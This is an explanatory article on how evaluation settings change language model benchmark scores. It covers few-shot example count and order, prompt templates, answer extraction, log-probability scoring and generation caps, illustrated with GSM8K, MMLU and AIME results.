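# How few-shot count, generation length, scoring rules and harness version change language model benchmark scores

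## How a benchmark score is produced

A language model benchmark is a set of questions and a method for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to judge whether a new method helps, and outsiders read them as a measure of what a model can do.

The percentage depends on the model, the questions and many choices made by whoever runs the test, such as how many solved examples to put before each question and how much the model may write. These choices are called *settings*, and they can change the score a lot. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that in 2023, three programs running the same test gave one model 64%, 64% and 49%.

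### Tokens, probabilities and kinds of model

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text (the *prompt*), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To get a whole answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

*Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt should give the same answer. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a number called the temperature has sharpened or flattened. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. With sampling, rerunning the same test usually gives a slightly different score.

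The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Such products get very small, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the string's *log-probability*, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the string. For example, an answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.05 and a log-probability of about −3.0.

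The score also depends on the type of model being tested. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow requests in a chat. A *reasoning model* has learned to write out long reasoning before its final answer. Some models let the user switch this reasoning on or off, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that doing so can reverse the conclusion of a comparison as well as change the score.

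### One question, from dataset to score

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set aside 7,500 of them for training and about 1,000 for testing. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each, and the solver must find her daily earnings. For this problem, the dataset also includes a worked solution (16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, 9 × 2 = 18 dollars) and a reference answer, 18.

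Before the model sees the question, the testing software wraps it in a *prompt template*, which differs between programs. *Your First Task*, a tutorial for the open-source testing program LM Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), has a sample task file that puts "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. The template in Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* includes instructions to work step by step and end with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". EvalScope is another testing program, and its template includes an instruction to put the final answer inside a "boxed" command from the typesetting language LaTeX.

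The *few-shot examples*, or shots, come next. These are solved questions placed before the real one to show the model what an answer should look like, so a 5-shot prompt has five. Inspect Evals uses ten by default and draws them at random from a fixed seed, so that every run gets the same ten. lm-eval uses none by default, unless the task file sets a number. LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* has one field for setting the string between a question and its answer (a space by default) and another for the string between two examples (a blank line by default).

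An instruction-tuned model is meant to receive input in a *chat template*, the special markers that wrapped each message during its training. The evaluator can apply the template or send plain text. With the template on, the evaluator can put the worked examples together in one message or present them as earlier turns of a conversation, with the answers shown as the model's own. A sample configuration for a GSM8K task in NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* turns on both the template and the conversational layout.

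The model then generates its answer, using the decoding method (greedy or sampling) and stopping rules that the evaluator has chosen. A *generation cap* is the largest number of new tokens the model may produce for one answer, and a *stop sequence* is a string at which the software ends the output. The lm-eval sample file uses greedy decoding and stops at the first blank line. This suits a base model, which would otherwise go on to invent a new problem after answering the one about Janet. But if a chat model leaves a blank line between the steps of its working, the software would keep only the first step and discard the answer.

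Suppose the model finishes its solution by writing that Janet makes 18 dollars a day. A program still has to find the 18, using a rule called the *extractor*. In the GSM8K extractor from XTuner, a toolkit for training models, strict mode accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, so it finds no answer in this sentence and the correct solution gets no credit. Flexible mode takes the last number in the text, which here is 18. But if the model had written that Janet makes 18 dollars a day by selling 9 eggs, flexible mode would have returned 9.

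The software then compares the extracted answer with the reference. Under *exact match* the two strings must agree, so someone has to decide beforehand whether "18.00" counts as "18". Finally, the software averages the scores over all the questions. This is simple for GSM8K, but some benchmarks can be averaged in more than one way. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging over subjects instead of questions changes MMLU scores by several percentage points.

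### Two ways of getting an answer

Janet's problem calls for *free generation*: the model writes and an extractor reads. When a test supplies the possible answers there is an alternative, *log-probability scoring*, in which the model writes nothing. The software attaches each option to the prompt in turn and asks how probable the model finds it. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made of tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$, the sum is

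$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

and the option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. What the options look like, and whether to correct for their length, are settings of their own.

Fixed answer options avoid the need to interpret prose. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain lm-eval, call the difficulty of interpreting it the "Key Problem" of the field, because one idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested.

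Log-probability scoring is an easier test than free generation, however, because it compares only the listed options. In an example from Hugging Face, a model gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three letters, but its most probable next token is "Zygote". Log-probability scoring marks the model correct, while under free generation it writes "Zygote" and fails. Which result is fairer depends on whether the tester wants to measure the information the model holds or its ability to give a usable answer. Many commercial services do not return log-probabilities, so testers often have to use free generation. A reasoning model also cannot work through the problem before answering if the software only checks the probabilities of the options.

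### The score as a function

Write $s(M, Q, c)$ for the score of model $M$ on questions $Q$ under settings $c$. For a test with free generation,

$$s(M, Q, c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,E_c(M_c(P_c(q_i))) = a_i\,\big].$$

Here $P_c$ turns question $q_i$ into a prompt, $M_c$ is the model decoding under the chosen cap and temperature, $E_c$ extracts an answer from the output, and $a_i$ is the reference answer. The bracket equals one if the extracted answer matches $a_i$ and zero otherwise. The prompt, the decoding and the extraction all depend on $c$.

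Now suppose one laboratory reports model $A$ under settings $c$ and another reports model $B$ under settings $d$. The gap between the published numbers splits in two:

$$s(A,Q,c) - s(B,Q,d) = \big[s(A,Q,c) - s(B,Q,c)\big] + \big[s(B,Q,c) - s(B,Q,d)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the models. The second contains only $B$, so it gives no information about $A$, and a reader who sees only the two published scores cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the second bracket. That bracket is guaranteed to be zero only when $c$ and $d$ are the same. The questions also have to match, and they do not always. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known coding benchmark because of infrastructure issues.

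One can measure the effect of a setting by changing it alone while holding the model and questions fixed, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) does. Comparisons are rarely this controlled in practice. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a re-run of 11 models on questions about Indian financial regulation. The re-run kept the same questions and scorer but capped every model's output at 512 tokens and accessed five of the models by a different route. Ten scores moved by at most 4.2 percentage points, some up and some down. The eleventh rose by 10.59 points, and the cause is unknown because several things had changed at once. For comparison, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting results, flags a model's scores on a benchmark as divergent when their range exceeds 5% of the scale.

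*What Broke & Why* recommends running both models through the identical test rather than comparing a careful measurement of your own model with a number from someone else's leaderboard. That removes the second bracket, but the first still depends on the settings $c$, so any finding that A beats B is relative to those settings. On one set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues found Mistral-7B ahead of Falcon-7B by 10 percentage points with one common style of prompt and by 46 with another. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports that on every alignment benchmark it covers, the choice of settings alone can change which of two models wins.

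### The benchmarks

Ten benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how settings move scores.

| Benchmark | Field | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage from four |
| WinoGrande | Commonsense | Decide which of two nouns fills the blank in a sentence |
| ARC-Challenge | Knowledge | Answer the harder part of a set of multiple-choice school science questions |
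| MMLU | Knowledge | Answer four-option questions in 57 subjects |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | Solve word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic |
| MATH | Mathematics | Solve school competition problems, whose answers are often formulas |
| AIME | Mathematics | Solve problems from a US invitational exam, whose answers are whole numbers up to 999 |
| HumanEval | Coding | Complete 164 short Python functions so that they pass tests |
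| MBPP | Coding | Write short Python programs from a brief description |
| SWE-bench | Coding | Repair reported faults in real software projects; "Verified" is a checked set of 500 |

Most of these benchmarks are at or near *saturation*, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues define in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the top models. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks and name HumanEval as a typical case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the best models match or exceed the human level on MMLU and have reached or approached it on AIME. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. Some of the remaining failures are due to faulty tests. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks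 models often fail have tests that reject working code.

Older benchmarks are still useful for studying the effects of settings, even though they are saturated. They take little compute to run, are widely known, and remain the best-studied cases of these effects. Saturation also makes settings more important in one respect, because when the leading models score within a point or two of each other, a setting that changes scores by three points can reorder them.

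### Harnesses, and why there is often no official procedure

An *evaluation harness* is software that builds the prompts, runs the model, reads the answers and computes the score for many benchmarks, so teams don't have to write new code for each one. Besides lm-eval, well-known harnesses include Stanford's HELM and Hugging Face's LightEval. Using a harness also lets a team tell others exactly what it ran by giving the task name and the code version.

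Many people also use "harness" for the software around an *agent*, which is a model that works in a loop with tools, for instance editing files and running commands. Anthropic distinguishes the "evaluation harness" from the "agent harness (or scaffold)". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that usage varies further, with some people reserving "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them. The simplest way to keep the two meanings apart is to say *harness* for the testing software and *scaffold* for everything that turns a model into an agent.

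A harness does not determine which settings are right. Many of the papers that introduced the benchmarks don't either, because they describe a kind of test that hardly anyone still runs. HellaSwag and ARC came out before GPT-3, the 2020 model that made few-shot prompting common, and nearly all the benchmarks in the table are older than ChatGPT. Biderman and colleagues looked at a selection of well-known benchmarks and found that common practice now differs from the original paper's method for all of them except MMLU and MATH.

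GSM8K is a good example. Cobbe and colleagues did not prompt a finished model with a few examples. They trained versions of GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems and gave them a calculator, which took over whenever the model wrote out a sum in the right notation. Their paper therefore offers no guidance on how many examples to show or what template to use, since neither question arose. (It does contain an early warning about answer style: a smaller model that they trained to give the answer at once, without intermediate steps, scored 5.2% instead of 20.6%.)

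Different teams adapted the old benchmarks in different ways. Many trace their methods to the GPT-3 paper, which described its procedures fairly fully but did not include code, and later groups made adjustments that they did not always write down. Biderman and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. For lm-eval, they follow whatever the people who train large models agree on, and use a clear official implementation only where there is no agreement. They do this because trainers are hard to persuade and often do not release their models, so anyone who wants a comparable score has to copy their set-up. The rule is sensible for comparability, but it lets the people with the most to gain from a high score choose the settings.

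Publishing official code for a benchmark does not ensure that everyone runs it the same way. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, came with such code, but Epoch AI found that practitioners now write their own versions. The four libraries it examined used four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one recent reasoning model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that prompt wording now matters little for reasoning models on simple tests, though it says the wording often mattered more with earlier models.

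## The number, choice and order of few-shot examples

Most of the text in a 5-shot prompt is examples. The evaluator decides how many examples to include, which ones, in what order, and whether to include the reasoning behind each answer. Each of these choices can change the score, sometimes by a lot, and for some models adding examples lowers it.

### What examples do for a model

Few-shot examples affect the answer only by changing which tokens are likely to come next, since they do not change the model's weights. If five solved problems each end with "The answer is" and a number, the model will very probably end its own solution the same way.

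Examples can show a model the answer format, the range of possible answers (for instance, one letter from A to D) and how much working to write. They could also teach the model something new, such as a method for solving the problem. If they mainly help the model follow the format, a low score without them may only mean that the answer extractor missed correct answers.

Min and colleagues (2022) suggested that few-shot examples mainly show a model what typical questions and answers look like, rather than what they mean. However, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that this study covered only classification tasks.

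Cheng and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models mathematics problems from GSM8K with eight worked examples, then replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Accuracy fell as they blanked out more. Examples with both the question and the working blanked out still helped, as long as they kept the closing phrase "So the answer is ...". Without that phrase, accuracy dropped to the *zero-shot* level, the level with no examples.

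Much of this benefit came from a mismatch in the scoring. The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, but the harness, OpenCompass, took the last number in the output as the answer. Models given no examples often used the box and lost credit for correct answers. Cheng and colleagues first changed the extractor to read the box only for the zero-shot scores, which then rose above the few-shot ones. This comparison was unfair, but when they used the corrected extractor for every condition, eight examples still gave about the same accuracy as none, or less.

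Even with the corrected extractor, examples clearly improved the scores of three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the examples supplied reasoning steps that these models struggle to produce themselves. That is plausible, but learning the answer format could still explain part of the gain, because a weak model may ignore the instruction to box its answer until it has seen an example.

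### How many examples people use

There is no standard number of few-shot examples. Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used 25 for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the leaderboard's 10 examples for HellaSwag with HELM's zero, and uses 5 for every task.

MMLU is more consistent because it came with a fixed prompt of five examples, which most evaluators kept. But lm-eval's default for MMLU is zero examples, according to the list of defaults used in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025). Someone who runs the task without setting the number of examples will get a zero-shot score, which is not comparable with the 5-shot scores in most publications.

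Model developers also use different numbers of examples. Somani (2024) collected the counts in developers' reports and found 11 examples for GSM8K and 4 for MATH. Yandex's report on its base model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), mostly uses five, but only one for coding tasks.

| Benchmark | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 (Open LLM Leaderboard), 5 (Gu and colleagues), 0 (lm-eval default) |
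| HellaSwag | 10 (Open LLM Leaderboard), 5 (Gu and colleagues), 0 (HELM and lm-eval default) |
| WinoGrande | 5 (Open LLM Leaderboard and Gu and colleagues), 0 (lm-eval default) |
| MMLU | 5 (original prompt), 0 (lm-eval default) |
| GSM8K | 11 (developers' reports in Somani), 10 (Inspect Evals default), 8 (Cheng and colleagues) |
| MATH | 5 (Yandex, on a subset of 500 problems), 4 (developers' reports in Somani) |
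| HumanEval | 1 (Yandex), 0 (developers' reports in Somani) |
| MBPP | 1 (Yandex) |

### How the count changes the scores of base models

Base models have the most to gain from examples because they haven't been trained to follow requests. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for the same models from different sources, which give a rough idea of the gain. Two of the sources, the Open LLM Leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper, scored answers in the same way, but the leaderboard used 25 examples and the paper used none.

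| Base model | ARC-Challenge, 0 examples | ARC-Challenge, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 42.6% | 47.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% | 59.4% |

The scores with 25 examples are 5 to 10 percentage points higher. Some of that gain could come from other differences between the two set-ups, such as the wording of the prompt. Still, all four models scored higher, and the strongest gained the most.

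Results in mathematics are less consistent. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tests five base models on GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The scores are *pass@20*, the share of questions for which at least one of 20 sampled answers is correct.

| Base model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, few-shot | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, few-shot |
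|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 83.3% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5% | 93.3% | 61.9% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3B | 56.7% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 93.0% | 52.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 79.1% |

The paper's results don't support its general conclusion that examples help base models. With examples, three of the five models did worse on GSM8K but better on MedCalc, and the other two did the opposite. Pass@20 may also hide some of the benefit of examples, because a model that uses the right format only one time in five will probably do so at least once in 20 attempts. Examples that fix its format would therefore improve its accuracy on a single attempt more than its pass@20.

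In coding, Yandex describes HumanEval and MBPP scores as sensitive to the number of examples. It also tested several base models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, both with one worked example and with none:

| Base model | LiveCodeBench, 1 example | LiveCodeBench, 0 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

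The three models are tied with one example but almost 26 points apart without it. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, scored 38.1% with one example, but Yandex left it out of the zero-shot comparison because its scores there stayed close to zero. These numbers do not isolate the effect of the example, because Yandex used greedy decoding with it and sampling at a temperature of 1 without it. They do show that a base model can look incapable under one reasonable set-up and competent under another.

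### How the count changes the scores of instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model can learn the format from the instructions, so examples help less. Cheng and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 with zero to eight examples, using the corrected extractor. Zero-shot accuracy was highest in most cases. On GSM8K, a few prompts with four or six examples scored higher, but only by about 0.2 percentage points. On MATH, which is harder, nearly all the few-shot prompts scored lower than zero-shot.

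The pattern is similar on MMLU. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on 1,000 questions without examples and 75.2% with five. The two-point difference could be due to chance.

Few-shot examples can change which problems a model gets wrong even when its total score barely moves. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. With the examples, 92 problems went from wrong to right and 91 went from right to wrong. This matters to anyone studying which questions a model fails, because the list depends on the prompt.

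### Do more than five examples matter?

Gu and colleagues limit their prompts to five examples to save computation. They argue that adding more generally makes no meaningful difference, citing the GPT-3 paper and a 2024 analysis by Barton.

The ARC-Challenge scores they collected allow a partial check. When the prompt listed the options with letters, Llama 2 13B scored 67.6% with 25 examples in Meta's tests and 67.3% with five in their own. Llama 3 8B scored 78.6% with 25 and 79.3% with five. Both differences are under one percentage point, even though the two teams used different examples. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that eight examples were no better than four.

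The claim looks right for the cases tested so far. It doesn't cover the difference between zero and five examples, where most of the large changes occur. A reader can probably compare a 5-shot ARC score with a 25-shot one if everything else matches. Comparing either with a zero-shot score is much riskier, especially for a base model.

### Which examples, and in what order

Two evaluators can both report a 5-shot score and still use very different prompts. They may choose different examples or order them differently. A harness that puts each example in its own chat turn also changes the prompt.

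Gu and colleagues picked their examples by hand from each benchmark's training set. They checked the examples' quality and balanced the correct answers, to avoid prompts where, for example, four of the five answers are A. Other evaluators draw examples at random or search for ones that suit the question. Cheng and colleagues compared seven selection methods, including picking at random, picking the most similar problems and picking those with the most complex solutions. For recent instruction-tuned models, none of the methods reliably beat using no examples.

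Order can matter even when the examples stay the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 MMLU questions five times. Each run used the same five examples in a different order. Numbering the examples by their original position, the results were:

| Order of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 35.8% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0% |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0% |
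| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8% |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9% |

The best order scored 34 percentage points higher than the worst, which was the original order. With 1,000 questions, chance would explain only about three points either way. But this was one small test on one model, and five examples can be arranged in 120 ways. The result shows that order can have a very large effect, but not how large the effect usually is.

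Some example orders probably led Qwen3-8B to answer in a form the extractor could not read. This is a more likely explanation for the drop in its score than the model knowing half as much about these subjects when the examples were reordered. *Inference for Reasoning Models* documents a similar failure, in which a mismatch between prompt and scoring method lowered a related model's MMLU score to the level of guessing. If about 70% of Qwen3-8B's readable answers were correct, nearly half of its answers in the worst order must have been unreadable to give a score of 35.8%.

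Another possibility is that some orders pushed the model towards one letter, whatever the question. The accuracies alone cannot settle this, but counts of unreadable answers and of how often the model chose each letter would. One hint is that the scores in the table group by the first example. The two orders that start with example 5 scored about 69%, the two that start with example 4 scored about 50%, and the one that starts with example 1 scored 36%. The last example seems to matter less, since two orders that end with example 3 are 19 points apart. With only five orders, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

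### Examples with and without working

A few-shot example can give only the answer or also show how to reach it. One problem that evaluators often use as an example for GSM8K asks how many trees workers planted in a grove that had 15 trees before they started and 21 when they finished. An answer-only example gives just "6" after the question. A worked example first explains that the workers must have planted 21 − 15 = 6 trees, then states the answer.

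The model tends to copy the style of the examples, so it matters whether they show worked steps or only answers. After several answer-only examples, it will probably write a number straight away, whereas after worked examples it writes out the steps first, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Wei and colleagues introduced this technique in 2022 as *chain-of-thought prompting*. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt can have a similar effect without any examples. Readers cannot tell from a label such as "8-shot" which type of example the evaluator used.

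Longer working in the examples also generally led to higher scores when Yandex varied its length on the 500-problem version of MATH, though some base models responded more than others. Yandex then chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several models. Its own model scored 91.1% using a prompt with long worked examples, so that score is not directly comparable with one from a prompt with short examples.

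Short examples can hurt a model's performance on hard problems, because the model may also copy their length. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when reasoning models were given five short solutions in the prompt on MATH, many of their correct answers had only about 100 tokens of reasoning. For this reason, Yandex uses no examples on its hardest mathematics tests and leaves the length of the reasoning up to the model.

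Cheng and colleagues tested whether better examples would help strong models more by giving Qwen2.5 models example solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The Qwen2.5 models usually scored higher with these solutions than with the standard eight examples, but rarely higher than with no examples. One exception was the largest Qwen2.5 model, which did better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with none.

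The researchers then replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX". In most cases accuracy barely fell, which suggests that these models made little use of the examples' content.

### Do examples help reasoning models?

Reasoning models have already learned to write long solutions, so they do not need examples of them. DeepSeek warned in its R1 report that few-shot prompts may lower the model's performance, and evaluated it without examples. OpenAI also advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models.

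In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether high-quality examples would change this. They used three Qwen3 models and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For each question from AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most relevant ones and added them to the prompt with R1's full reasoning for each.

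Adding examples lowered every model's accuracy on both benchmarks, and adding more lowered it further. On AIME, one example reduced accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. The losses on GPQA-Diamond were smaller, at 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

Wang and colleagues found two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the model treated the new question as if it were the example and copied steps from it almost word for word. Other times it failed to adapt a useful method. One question was about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out choosing three adjacent chairs. The example had a rule against certain adjacent pairs, and its method of listing every forbidden pattern would have worked here too. Instead, the model wrongly ruled out any two adjacent chairs.

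To see where the harm arises, the researchers split the process into two stages. For a question $x$ and examples $D$, the model first writes its reasoning $z$ and then its answer $y$:

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D).$$

The researchers let the model write its reasoning with the examples in view, then removed them before it wrote the answer, so that the last term became $p(y \mid x, z)$. This worked better than leaving the examples in, but not as well as having none. The examples therefore seem to harm both the reasoning and the final answer.

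This is strong evidence against few-shot prompts that use the most similar problem as the example for each question. It may overstate the harm from ordinary few-shot prompts, because a closely matched example makes copying more likely. Most benchmarks use the same few examples for every question, and these usually have less in common with it.

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, using AIME 2024 and between zero and five examples:

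| Examples | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 43.3% |

A single example appears to raise the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 56.7%. The benchmark has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the smaller changes in score mean little. But the 32B model's gain is 14 questions, which is too large to dismiss as chance.

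The zero-shot scores are suspicious. Ge and colleagues measured 6.7% for the 7B model, but Wang and colleagues measured 42% for the same model, also without examples, on the following year's AIME. Ge and colleagues replaced the chat template with a plain prompt that put "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. Without examples, the 32B model wrote phrases such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem, which suggests that it was stuck in a loop. With five examples, the average fell to 2.6. The examples may therefore have compensated for a prompt that did not suit the model, rather than improved its reasoning.

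Another of their results supports this explanation. For an 8B model built on Llama, they used the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which look more like a chat. That model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 and 78.2% on GSM8K without examples, but only 23.3% and 69.1% with five examples. It also has a different base model from the others, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A clean test would be to run all the models with their proper chat template, with and without examples.

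If examples help weak models but do nothing for strong ones, or even harm them, no single number of examples is fair to all models. Somani suggested in 2024 testing large models zero-shot, or with two examples at most, and continuing to test small models with several. This would bring each model's score closer to its best. But part of the gap between a small model's score and a large one's would then come from the difference in prompts.

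## The generation cap and stop sequences

Worked examples influence how much a model writes. The generation cap and stop sequences can end an answer before the model has finished.

Evaluators set the cap with a parameter called max_new_tokens in Hugging Face's software and max_tokens in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A small cap is enough for a single label or a short phrase, but a model that works through a problem before answering can need hundreds or thousands of tokens.

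### How truncation produces a wrong answer

Suppose a model solves the problem about Janet's ducks like this: "She eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4, which leaves 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. She sells them for 2 dollars each, so she makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. #### 18". If the generation cap cuts this off just after "= 9", an extractor that searches for "####" finds nothing, and one that takes the last number returns 9. Either way, the harness marks the question wrong, although every step up to the cutoff was right.

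The final score does not distinguish this failure from a real mistake, but the *truncation rate*, the share of answers that reached the cap, helps. A low score with a high truncation rate may be due to the cap rather than the model.

### One model under different caps

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a test in which Qwen3-8B answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions under seven generation caps. The prompts, the extractor and the greedy decoding stayed the same.

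| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Changing only the generation cap moved the score by 93 percentage points. Most of the change came between 128 and 512 tokens, and raising the cap from 256 to 512 added 40 points.

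A second sweep continued to 4,096 tokens and recorded how much the model actually wrote:

| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 93.25% | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | 93.25% | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | 93.18% | 293.3 |

Accuracy levels off at about 1,024 tokens. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven final answers, of which one went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. The two sweeps differ by one question at 512 and 1,024 tokens.

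Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens also added few tokens to the output, because most answers ended long before the cap. The average length rose by 1%, which adds up to about 3,800 tokens over the whole test. A single answer that ran from the old limit to the new one would account for 3,072 of them.

### When the answer appears

At a cap of 256 tokens, the model finished only 40.8% of its responses but scored 51.55%, so at least about 140 truncated responses were marked correct. In many of these, the model had probably already given its final answer and was still writing. A few were probably correct by luck, since 18 responses were marked correct even at a cap of 16 tokens.

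What matters is therefore when the correct answer appears, rather than when the output ends. Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens the model has written when it completes its correct answer to question $i$, or infinity if it never gives one. Accuracy at cap $L$ is then the share of questions whose correct answer appears within $L$ tokens:

$$\text{acc}(L) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,T_i \le L\,].$$

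With greedy decoding, a larger cap should only extend the same text, so accuracy can only rise with $L$. Judging by the first sweep, about 47% of the questions had their answer between tokens 129 and 256, and another 40% between tokens 257 and 512.

The formula assumes that the extractor still finds the correct answer if the model keeps writing. This can fail because the extractor may take a later number instead. That may be how one answer became wrong at 4,096 tokens.

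Two models can swap ranks as the cap rises. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, a terse model that can solve 80 of them and a wordy model that can solve 90:

| Cap (tokens) | Terse model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 200 | 78% | 40% |
| 300 | 80% | 76% |
| 400 | 80% | 90% |

The terse model wins at every cap up to 300 tokens, by as much as 45 points, but loses by 10 points at 400. The models are the same throughout, and each score is correct for its cap.

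The same model can also write shorter answers in one set-up than in another. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 questions, also with greedy decoding and reasoning mode off. At a cap of 256 tokens it scored 87.5%, 36 points more than in the sweeps above. At 512 tokens the gap was only about one point (93.1% and 92.0%).

Output length is the likely explanation. At the 512-token cap, the model wrote an average of 152 tokens in Nie and colleagues' set-up but 286 in the other, perhaps because the prompts differed. A cap that doesn't hurt the score with one prompt can therefore lower it sharply with another.

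### Reasoning that uses up the cap

With a reasoning model, the reasoning and the final answer usually count towards the same cap. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens. The model used all 256 tokens for reasoning, never began its answer and scored 8.4%.

Nie and colleagues compared the two modes of Qwen3-8B under equal caps on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH:

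| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

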